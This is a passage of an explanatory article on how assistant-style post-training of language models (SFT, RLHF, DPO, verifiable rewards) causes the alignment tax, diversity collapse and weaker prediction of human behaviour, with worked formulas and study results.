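# Capabilities that assistant-style fine-tuning leaves underdeveloped in language models

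## How a language model is turned into an assistant

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network until it accurately predicts a very large body of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, which covers everything after that, they train it further until it answers questions, follows instructions and keeps a steady, helpful manner. Post-training produces chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

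Post-training produces much of what people value in a chatbot, but also some of its gaps. An assistant may write less varied text than the base model it was trained from, predict people's behaviour less well, or wait for instructions when it would be better to take some initiative. Each of these gaps could be damage from post-training, a habit that a better prompt removes, or a skill that nobody trained. Telling these explanations apart starts with understanding how post-training works.

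### From continuing text to answering it

A base model is a network that has had only pretraining. It continues text, and nothing in its training marks a question as something to answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares how two models complete the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". One is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, and the other is Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from that base model. Both models named George W. Bush, but the base model went on to write about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties, while Tülu 3 added his dates in office and stopped after two sentences.

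Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts paired with good replies and train the base model to reproduce the replies, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example replies and used some 13,000 prompts for this step. Tülu 3 used about a million examples, most of them machine-written.

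In SFT, a template labels each message in a conversation as coming from the system (standing instructions), the user or the assistant. Lambert explains that developers normally mask the user's messages so that only the assistant's replies count towards the training error. SFT therefore gives the model extensive training in writing the assistant's replies, but none in writing the user's messages.

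### Preferences, rewards and the pull of the starting model

SFT trains the model on one acceptable reply per prompt, which gives it no information about which of two acceptable replies people would prefer. People also find it easier to compare replies than to write them, so the next step is to collect comparisons. For InstructGPT, a contractor ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, which gives up to 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues gathered rankings on 33,000 prompts, and their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

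From these pairs developers fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / ( exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) )

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies to the same prompt. If the scores are equal, each reply has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and if A scores two points higher, its predicted chance is 88%. Fitting adjusts the network so that its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

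Then comes reinforcement learning. The model writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (for InstructGPT, proximal policy optimization, or PPO) shifts the model towards replies that score well. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF. Its weak point is that the reward model only approximates what people like, and a strong optimizer will find replies that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from where it started. The objective is to maximise

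E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

In this expression, x is a prompt, y is a reply, π is the model in training, and π(y | x) is the probability it gives to reply y after prompt x. π₀ is the starting model, usually the one that SFT produced. E is an average over prompts and over replies generated by the model in training, so the first term is the expected reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over those same replies, of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x). It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities, and it grows as the model in training gives more probability to replies that were unlikely under the starting model. β sets the weight of this penalty, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its start. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02.

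The best possible π for this objective has a closed form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put to practical use:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The new probability of each reply is proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the reply's reward. Dividing each product by Z(x), the sum of the products over all possible replies, makes the probabilities add up to one.

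At the optimum, RLHF reweights the replies that the starting model could already produce. Suppose the starting model has three possible replies, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the third scores one point above the other two. With β at 1, the third reply rises from 20% to about 40%. With β at 0.1, it rises to more than 99.9%. The other two keep their ratio of five to three in both cases because they have equal rewards. A reply that the starting model would almost never write needs a very large reward to become common.

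*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) treats reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. It also shows that without the penalty, the objective drives the model towards a degenerate distribution, because nothing preserves the spread of its outputs. Even with a penalty, preference training tends to reduce variety among replies to the same prompt, an effect called diversity collapse.

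### DPO and checkable rewards

RLHF in this form is laborious. It involves training several large models and drawing fresh samples throughout. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of most of that by turning the closed form around. Solved for the reward, the formula gives β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two replies to the same prompt, so the awkward prompt term, which contains Z(x), cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from a preference pair:

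loss = −log σ( β · log( π(A) / π₀(A) ) − β · log( π(B) / π₀(B) ) )

A is the preferred reply and B is the rejected one, with their shared prompt omitted. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Lowering the loss makes A more likely relative to B, and the effect is stronger for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Training uses no separate reward model and no sampling.

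*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) compared PPO and DPO. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one. Their average scores were close, with DPO slightly ahead, but the paper notes that more tuning might have improved PPO's score.

The same project named a later addition, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It keeps the objective above but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer and gives 10 points if it is correct and none otherwise. Lambert and colleagues used about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions with constraints that a program can test. In this small run, their 8-billion-parameter model improved modestly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 84.3% to 87.6%. DeepSeek's R1 made the method famous by scaling it up, though reinforcement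 learning still took only 147,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining the base model. Reinforcement learning's share of training compute has grown since then.

### What a preference record contains

A typical record in a preference dataset contains a user's request, one or more candidate replies, and a rater's immediate judgment. Ouyang and colleagues describe a training environment that presents a random customer prompt, takes one reply, returns a reward and ends the episode. Lambert notes that developers can also model longer conversations, but that in the standard setup a reply doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

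A rater who scores a career plan judges how it reads. Nobody follows the plan for a year and reports back, so the reward contains no information about its long-run consequences.

Fine-tuning prompts are sampled from a dataset, so the model is always given its task. No training example shows a model deciding what is worth doing or starting work that nobody requested. Contractors on InstructGPT also skipped requests whose task was very unclear, which probably removed some cases where the best reply would have been a clarifying question.

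The speaker hardly varies either. Even when a prompt asks for a story or a pirate's voice, the rater grades the response as an assistant's work. The InstructGPT rating form had a box for marking output as "inappropriate for customer assistant".

Variety across samples is missing in a subtler way. The reward model scores each reply alone, so ten near-copies of a good reply earn as much as ten different replies of the same quality. Only the KL penalty pulls the other way, and only as far as the starting model was varied itself. (Brainstorming made up 11% of the InstructGPT prompts, but a varied list inside one reply is a different thing.)

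A model may still have an ability that is missing from its fine-tuning data, so deficits have to be measured, not inferred from the data alone. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although code was rare in its fine-tuning data and more than 96% of that data was English. It often replied to foreign-language instructions in English.

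### The alignment tax

The first well-known measurement came with InstructGPT. Raters preferred the largest version's replies to those of its base model, GPT-3, 85% of the time, but its scores dropped on several public benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax", a loss of performance from making a model behave as people want. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models, with worked examples in the prompt. F1 and BLEU both measure overlap with a reference answer.

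| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, reasoning over paragraphs (F1) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (accuracy) | 0.791 | 0.759 | 0.820 |

To remedy this, the team added updates during reinforcement learning that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text, with eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement-learning episode. This recovered most of the lost performance, as the last column shows, and raters liked the replies about as much as before.

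A stronger KL penalty did not have the same effect. When the team raised β on the smallest model to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, the reading scores still fell short and the reward dropped sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on customers' prompts, so it does not directly discourage the model from getting worse at translation if customers seldom ask for it.

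The repair also looks weaker without worked examples in the prompt. On DROP, GPT-3 scored 27.53 in this setting, the RLHF model 13.08 and the repaired version only 15.23. SFT alone had already lowered the score to 15.79. The RLHF model was therefore over 14 points below GPT-3 but under 3 below the SFT model, so the size of the alignment tax depends heavily on the baseline. Current papers still use different baselines. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) starts from the pretrained model's score, while *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the reference model's, which leaves out any loss from earlier training.

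The alignment tax still exists, at least in small models. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version of DPO and tested it on three tasks about financial filings. The model's score fell by 0.55 points on extracting fields from a passage, which was within the margin Yuan had set in advance for no real change. It fell by 3.52 points on writing a structured tool call, and by 30 on classifying queries, where the model had to reply with only one of five labels. The largest drop was on the task with the shortest answers, and most of the preferred replies in training were about 200 words long. With only three tasks, Yuan does not claim that this difference in length caused the drop.

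The study also shows that strict scoring can make a capability seem to collapse. Partway through training, the model scored 62% on extraction under strict text matching, but 99% once the scorer treated "Item 1" and "1" as the same answer.

### Untrained, hidden and lost abilities

A low score after post-training can mean quite different things, and the remedies differ accordingly.

An ability is *untrained* if no stage of training developed it. InstructGPT offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, instead of rejecting the false premise. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is because few of their training prompts contained false premises. GPT-3 also accepted the premise, so post-training had not removed an ability to reject it.

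A *hidden* ability is present but does not show by default. For example, GPT-3's score on DROP without examples in the prompt fell from 27.53 to 15.79 after SFT. With a few worked examples, however, the SFT model could still do the task, scoring 35.85 compared with the original model's 35.27.

A *lost* ability is one that the base model had and later training degraded. Translation after plain RLHF may be an example, since the model was still 13 points behind GPT-3 with fifteen worked examples in the prompt. Predicting human behaviour may be another. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models beat their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison, whatever the prompt format. Neither case is certain, because a different prompt might still bring the ability back, and distinguishing hidden abilities from missing ones takes several kinds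 of test.

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" loosely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses it only for knowledge that training has suppressed, and uses "catastrophic forgetting" for knowledge that training has erased. The InstructGPT team used "alignment tax" for any drop in performance.

Lambert describes an "elicitation" view of post-training, on which it mostly draws out what the base model already contains. According to a stronger version, the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model gets nearly all its knowledge and skill from pretraining, and alignment only selects a format. Lambert rejects the stronger version and expects even the elicitation view to hold only for light post-training. Heavier post-training, such as reinforcement learning on mathematics, can lead a base model to write long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests.

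Leading developers now do heavy post-training. In several 2026 recipes, they train specialist models, each with its own SFT and extensive reinforcement learning, and then distil them into one model. Kimi K3 used nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 more than ten. This change coincided with demand for coding agents, which are models that act over many steps through tools. Current assistants are therefore trained on agent tasks as well as on agreeable single replies. "Assistant-style" training is one part of their post-training, and a weakness in the finished model may come from that part, from another part, or from pretraining.

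## Why preference training narrows what a model produces

The closed form for the best possible model under RLHF already contains one reason for diversity collapse. Take two replies to the same prompt, A and B, and divide A's probability by B's. Z(x) cancels, which leaves:

π(A) / π(B) = π₀(A) / π₀(B) · exp( ( r(A) − r(B) ) / β )

Preference training multiplies the ratio of two replies' probabilities in the starting model by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards therefore leave the ratio unchanged. With a gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.05, the multiplier is about 7.4, so two replies that started out equally likely end up at 88% and 12%.

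Preference training can turn a slight majority among raters into nearly uniform output. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.1 means that about 52.5% of people would choose A, but the trained model produces A 88% of the time, and more than 99% of the time at InstructGPT's β of 0.02.

### A collapsed target

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue from this ratio that the objective's optimum is a collapsed model, so better optimization or more computing power wouldn't help. They describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that value, if two replies were equally likely before training, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring one more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other.

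Rewards from a checking program cause a different problem. Every correct answer usually earns the same reward, so the optimal trained model keeps the starting model's ratio between correct answers, whatever the value of β. If the starting model uses one valid method 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal trained model.

When two replies differ in both reward and starting probability, β determines which becomes more likely. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, a common reply has a reward of 0.75 and a reply about seven times rarer has a reward of 1. The two become equally likely when β is about 0.13. A larger β makes the common reply more likely, while lowering β to 0.05 makes the rare reply about 22 times as likely as the common one.

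Some researchers attribute the narrowing to the direction of the KL penalty. The usual "reverse" penalty averages over replies from the model in training, so it penalizes the model only slightly when it stops writing something that the starting model used to write. GX-Chen and colleagues show that it is unreliable to expect more variety from a "forward" penalty, which averages over the starting model's replies. A forward penalty has a different optimum, but in common settings that optimum is narrow too. *Beyond Mode Collapse* also attributes the narrowing to reverse KL, but this objection does not apply to its remedy. It uses an approximation of forward KL to pull the model towards a target distribution over a group of sampled solutions, rather than to hold the model near its start.

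### Changing the rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy is to adjust the rewards until the optimum is varied. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good reply. Among the good replies in a batch, it takes the one with the highest probability under the starting model as an anchor, z. Every good reply y then gets this reward:

r(z) + β · ( log π₀(z) − log π₀(y) )

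In the closed form, π₀(y) now cancels, so all good replies become equally likely. Suppose two correct answers both have a reward of 1, β is 0.05, and the starting model gives them probabilities of 60% and 4%. MARA leaves the common answer's reward at 1 and raises the rare one's to about 1.14, which is just enough to make them equally likely. Replies below the threshold keep their original rewards.

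The team first tried this on a toy task, training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either. Under ordinary training, all but one run ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

Equal rewards should have preserved the starting ratio, so the ordinary runs seem to have collapsed further than the formula predicts. Unless that ratio was already extreme, something in the training process probably adds to the narrowing. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to maximizing average reward, a pressure that the KL penalty counteracts but does not remove. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability, so an answer earns less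 reward as it becomes more common.

MARA's results on ordinary chat were mixed. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user prompts with a reward model, then counted the distinct kinds of answer it gave to creative questions. The count was 4.01 before training, 3.96 after training with a standard algorithm (GRPO) and 4.62 after training with the better version of MARA. That version also scored highest on a separate reward model. But a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193 under both GRPO and that version of MARA.

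### Raters prefer familiar text

So far the rewards have been taken as given, but they come from people, and people have tastes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of diversity collapse to typicality bias, a tendency to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. Psychologists have found similar effects elsewhere: people come to like things they have met before, and judge easily read statements to be truer. Leaving out a noise term, Zhang and colleagues write the reward as:

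r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π₀(y | x)

Here r_true is how useful the reply really is, and α is the strength of the bias. The reply's log-probability under the base model stands in for familiarity, since pretraining teaches a base model what text is usually like. Putting this reward into the closed form gives:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r_true(x, y) / β )

Among equally useful replies, training therefore raises each starting probability to a power above one and rescales the results to sum to one. If α is four times β, the power is 5, and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. The ratios between these replies change because raters prefer the more familiar ones.

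To check that α is above zero, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each reply separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable reply tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The fitted α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using Llama 3.1 405B Base to measure familiarity, and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another base model, GLM 4.5.

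These estimates are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The fit used log-probability per token, but the formula requires the log-probability of the whole reply, so dividing 0.57 by a developer's β doesn't give the real exponent. Equally correct replies can also differ in quality, so raters who prefer a familiar phrasing may be rewarding its clarity rather than showing bias.

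### Random numbers, games and poems

If post-training sharpens probabilities in this way, it should exaggerate whatever the base model already slightly preferred. West and Potts (2025) saw this happen with random numbers in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. They compared Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four post-trained versions: Meta's Llama-Instruct, and Tülu 3 after SFT, after DPO and after full training. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers.

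The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly, with 7 slightly ahead. The post-trained versions strongly favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. By a standard statistical measure, the post-trained versions were roughly ten or more times further from an even spread than the base models.

Asking for ten numbers at once made the overall frequencies more even. At 70 billion parameters, all three Tülu versions produced more even frequencies than the base model, partly by avoiding repeats. Random sequences of this kind most often contain three repeats, and so did the base models' sequences, but the post-trained models' sequences most often contained none.

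Predictability is a greater disadvantage in a game against an opponent who can exploit it. West and Potts had the models play rock paper scissors and a version of hide and seek against a program that could see their move probabilities and always countered the most likely move. The table shows the percentage of rounds the 70-billion-parameter models won minus the percentage they lost.

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
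|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, full training | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

In hide and seek, the Tülu model lost about 45 points during supervised fine-tuning and another 36 during preference training with DPO, so preference training accounts for only part of the drop. In rock paper scissors, the post-trained models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, as people often do.

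An assistant can avoid the simplest of these failures by using a random number generator, but originality in writing is harder to get from a tool. West and Potts had the 70-billion-parameter base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tülu 3 write four-line poems on everyday topics, and people made 720 pairwise comparisons of the poems. They judged the base model's poem the most original in all four contests, but never the most pleasant. Its most original coffee poem was about adenosine and neurotransmitters, while both assistants wrote about aroma and the morning.

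Raters preferred a base-model poem overall in only one of the four contests. Across the poems, preference correlated with pleasantness at 0.34 and with originality at −0.08. The study was small, with four topics and three models, but the result fits typicality bias. If raters choose the pleasant poem, a reward model fitted to their choices will favour pleasant poems.

### Asking for a distribution instead of a reply

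A model that keeps giving the same answer may still have information about the alternatives. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used prompts for which every option should have been equally likely, and got the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the most likely option led by over 14 nats, or odds of more than a million to one. Raising the temperature setting evens out a model's probabilities, but commercial services don't allow a temperature high enough to overcome a lead that large.

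As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which asks the model to describe a distribution of responses. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. A collapsed model will still give its most typical response, but the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied set. The user can also ask for responses with probabilities below some threshold, and lower thresholds gave more variety.

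*Verbalized Sampling* tested the method on 2025 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The table compares the method with asking for one reply at a time and with asking for a plain list. The main figures measure how far apart the replies were in meaning, from 0 for identical to 100. The figures in brackets are people's ratings of how different the two replies in a pair were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

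| Task | One reply at a time | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 (1.90) | 18.3 (2.07) | 21.9 (2.39) |
| Stories | 22.2 (2.74) | 29.6 (2.76) | 34.7 (3.06) |
| Jokes | 30.0 (1.83) | 58.8 (2.93) | 62.5 (3.01) |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain in variety comes from asking for several at once. The probabilities add little there but matter more for poems and stories. The basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, according to an AI judge, though less in larger models. Having the model reason first raised variety further and slightly improved quality in the larger models.

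The variety can also improve synthetic training data. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 competition mathematics problems and trained small models on them. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on three mathematics tests fell from 40.7% to 34.5% after training on problems written one at a time, but rose to 45.5% after training on problems from verbalized sampling.

In one comparison, the method recovered about 67% of the base model's variety, so the post-trained model could still produce much of what it seemed to have lost. The other third may be lost, or a better prompt may recover it.

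Developers can also change the preference data. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several ways to do this. For example, DivPO keeps replies that are rare but good, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The mathematics above concerns preference training and reinforcement learning, but a finished assistant has also been through SFT. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss at each stage. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage of training. All 13 checkpoints in the study have 7 billion parameters, and they belong to three lineages that share one base model:

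- Think models reason at length before answering. Their SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million reasoning traces from only two teacher models. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their SFT started from the Think model after its own SFT and used about 2.2 million examples from a broader mix of sources.
- RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no SFT or DPO.

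Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks, including summarization, coding, mathematics, stories and questions about contested values. They compared only the final answers, not the reasoning. Their main measure was the average distance in meaning between replies to the same prompt. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
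|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

SFT removed the most variety in both of the full lineages. DPO accounted for a large share of the loss only in Instruct, where SFT had left more variety to remove. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, because a model that imitates two similar teachers learns a narrow range of answers. This is plausible, and Instruct's broader SFT data brought back some of the variety that Think's SFT had removed. But the two lineages also differ in starting point and answer format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers.

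RL-Zero is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of GX-Chen and colleagues' theory, because it was trained without a KL penalty yet kept almost all of the base model's variety. One likely reason is that the theory describes the end point of training, and the RL-Zero models stopped well short of it. They answered 49% to 61% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

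The team also tested whether reasoning before answering was making the answers alike. When they made the Think models skip the reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 18%, but the answers did not regain their variety. They conclude that improving how a finished model is used cannot fix the problem by itself. However, they tested only one such change, and verbalized sampling is a counterexample to any strong version of the claim.

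The benefit that came with the lost variety is clearest in stories. For each prompt, the base model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 effectively different ones, and the Think and Instruct models' to about 2.6. Even so, an AI judge preferred the Think and Instruct stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept the base model's variety and won only about half of its comparisons. It isn't hard to beat a base model at following a prompt, but each reader was probably still better off with the assistant's story.

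The trained models' wording became more varied even as their stories became more alike. Think scored 0.80 on a measure of distinct phrases, compared with 0.23 for the base model, so a test of wording alone would have missed the growing similarity between stories.

### Removing errors or narrowing good answers

According to Karouzos and colleagues, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue that the fall in variety is just quality control. For example, a base model that gets a sum wrong in six different ways is more varied than a model that gets it right, but losing the wrong answers does no harm.

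The GSM8K results support this reply. Every model in the study, with or without post-training, solved between 94% and 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, but the base model was right on only 56% of first attempts. On this test, post-training mostly made models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve.

Training can reduce variety by removing errors or by narrowing the range of correct answers. To separate these effects, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks whose answers a program can check, and measured variety among all 16 replies and then among only the correct ones. If training had only removed errors, variety among the correct replies would have stayed the same. Narrowing of correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the fall in variety on HumanEval, a coding test; 38% on MBPP, another coding test; 57% to 64% on mathematics; and 83% on IFEval, which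 tests whether a reply obeys instructions about its form.

The quality-control reply is therefore nearly right about one coding test and mostly wrong about instruction following. This check doesn't work for stories or contested questions, because they have no correct answers to filter by.

Narrowing among correct answers also makes repeated attempts less useful, because each one adds less new information. Taking the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's GSM8K accuracy by 24% but Think's by only 0.4%, partly because Think was already near the ceiling. Two models that both scored about 49% on an algebra test allow a fairer comparison. The one with twice as much variety among its correct answers gained 15% from voting, and the other gained 7%.

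### Similarity between models

Different models may also converge on the same answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor involving time. They reported that the answers formed two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. They also found that a single model usually gave very similar replies to the same prompt, with an average similarity above 0.8 (where 1 means identical) in 79% of cases. They warned of a long-term threat to human creativity.

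Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found it weaker than it looked. Jiang and colleagues had compared their similarity scores with scores for replies to unrelated prompts, which average about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same question will score higher. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

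Some convergence remains under the stricter test. In the original data, 61% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The river appeared in 90% of the time metaphors from 43 of the original study's models and in 80% of those from 15 more recent models. The weaver, supposedly the second cluster, appeared in 3% and 14%. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so the best-known example shows more convergence than is typical.

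Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. People might also heavily favour the river, which is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few answers through crowdsourcing but discarded them because they suspected language models had written most of them. Similarity between finished assistants also doesn't show that preference training is the cause, because the models share much of their pretraining text.

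Prompts can at least partly shift the pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the answers more varied in meaning on most measures. Among answers that a labelling model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The models may mostly have expressed the same few ideas in new ways.

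### Too little variety compared with what?

A model can be too narrow or too varied only relative to some target. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures this with the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent replies to the same prompt are the same. It equals the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible replies. In the earlier example, the target probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a collision probability of 0.38, and typicality bias with a power of 5 raises it to 0.85 for the model. Dividing the model's figure by the target's gives a ratio of about 2.2. The model is too narrow if this ratio is above one and too varied if it is below one.

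The team compared programs from four small instruction-tuned models with programs people had written for the same tasks, judging them by structural similarity rather than exact matches. The typical ratios between model and human variety ran from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models produced less varied programs than people did, but both Qwen models produced more varied ones, so an assistant isn't necessarily less varied than people.

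Some of the extra variety in the Qwen result may have been bugs, however, because the models' programs only had to be valid Python, while the human programs had all passed their tests.

Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models on the human programs, and every typical ratio moved closer to one. Fine-tuning on human answers to opinion surveys had the same effect. About 3,000 examples brought every model within 10% of the human level, although one model became much narrower before it recovered. They also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model, so a model that learns to match its target must also match the target's variety.

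This helps to explain the Olmo results. SFT pulls a model towards the variety of its examples, so it has no built-in tendency to narrow the model, but examples from two similar teachers don't vary much. In preference training, the target is itself narrower than the range of good replies. As Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge, collecting more preference data doesn't remove this narrowing. If raters favour familiar text, a larger sample of their choices only gives a more precise estimate of that bias.

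## Predicting what people write and do

To predict people, a model has to give each possible response a probability close to how often people produce it, including responses that are rude, mistaken or dull. Pretraining pushes a model towards this directly, but preference training pushes it towards the responses that raters like, which may not be what people write or do. An assistant that gives everyone the same good answer may satisfy every user, but it would be bad at predicting what a hundred different people would say.

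### Scoring a prediction

The usual score is negative log-likelihood (NLL), minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are better. If a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to three successive words of a text, their NLLs are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to the power of that average, which here is 4. The model predicted the text as well as one that spread its probability evenly over four words, including the correct one, at each step.

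The score penalizes overconfidence. Suppose 60% of people answer a question with A, 30% with B and 10% with C. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an average NLL of 0.90, the best possible. A model that gives 90%, 8% and 2% scores 1.21. Measuring only accuracy would miss this difference, because both models rank A first and so predict 60% of people correctly.

### Text that the model did not write

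Li, Shi and colleagues made an early systematic case that assistants lose some of this ability in *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024). They compared two base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with assistants built from them: Llama 2 Chat, Tulu 2 and an RLHF version of OLMo. The nine test collections included Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers, news published after the models were built, instruction data and three sets of chat conversations.

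The assistants consistently predicted text worse than their base models did, on Wikipedia and even on chat conversations, which are close to what assistants learn to produce. RLHF trains a model to write replies that score well, which it can do without being able to predict the other replies in a collection of chats.

Part of the loss could come from the overconfidence in the example above. To check, the team used the Shannon game on stories with the last word missing. The game's score is the number of wrong words a model ranks above the right one, regardless of their exact probabilities.

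| Llama 2 model | Exact word predicted | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 68.4% | 7.6 |
| 7B Chat | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| 70B base | 67.6% | 6.2 |
| 70B Chat | 66.5% | 8.6 |

Sharpening a model's probabilities doesn't change their order, so something else must have changed too. The larger model's first guess was almost as good as before, and most of the decline was in its lower-ranked guesses.

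Li and colleagues then trained the base models and the assistants further on text from each collection. The assistants still did worse than the base models, which suggests that a little more training doesn't restore the ability. But the base models had the same extra training, so an assistant could have regained everything it lost and still been behind. The team concludes only that recovery isn't trivial.

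### Answers built around fixed phrases

The proposed explanation is that assistants give up some predictive ability to plan. When an assistant continued its own text, its most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for a base model. The assistants were not overconfident in this way on text written by people, where they gave non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens than the base models did.

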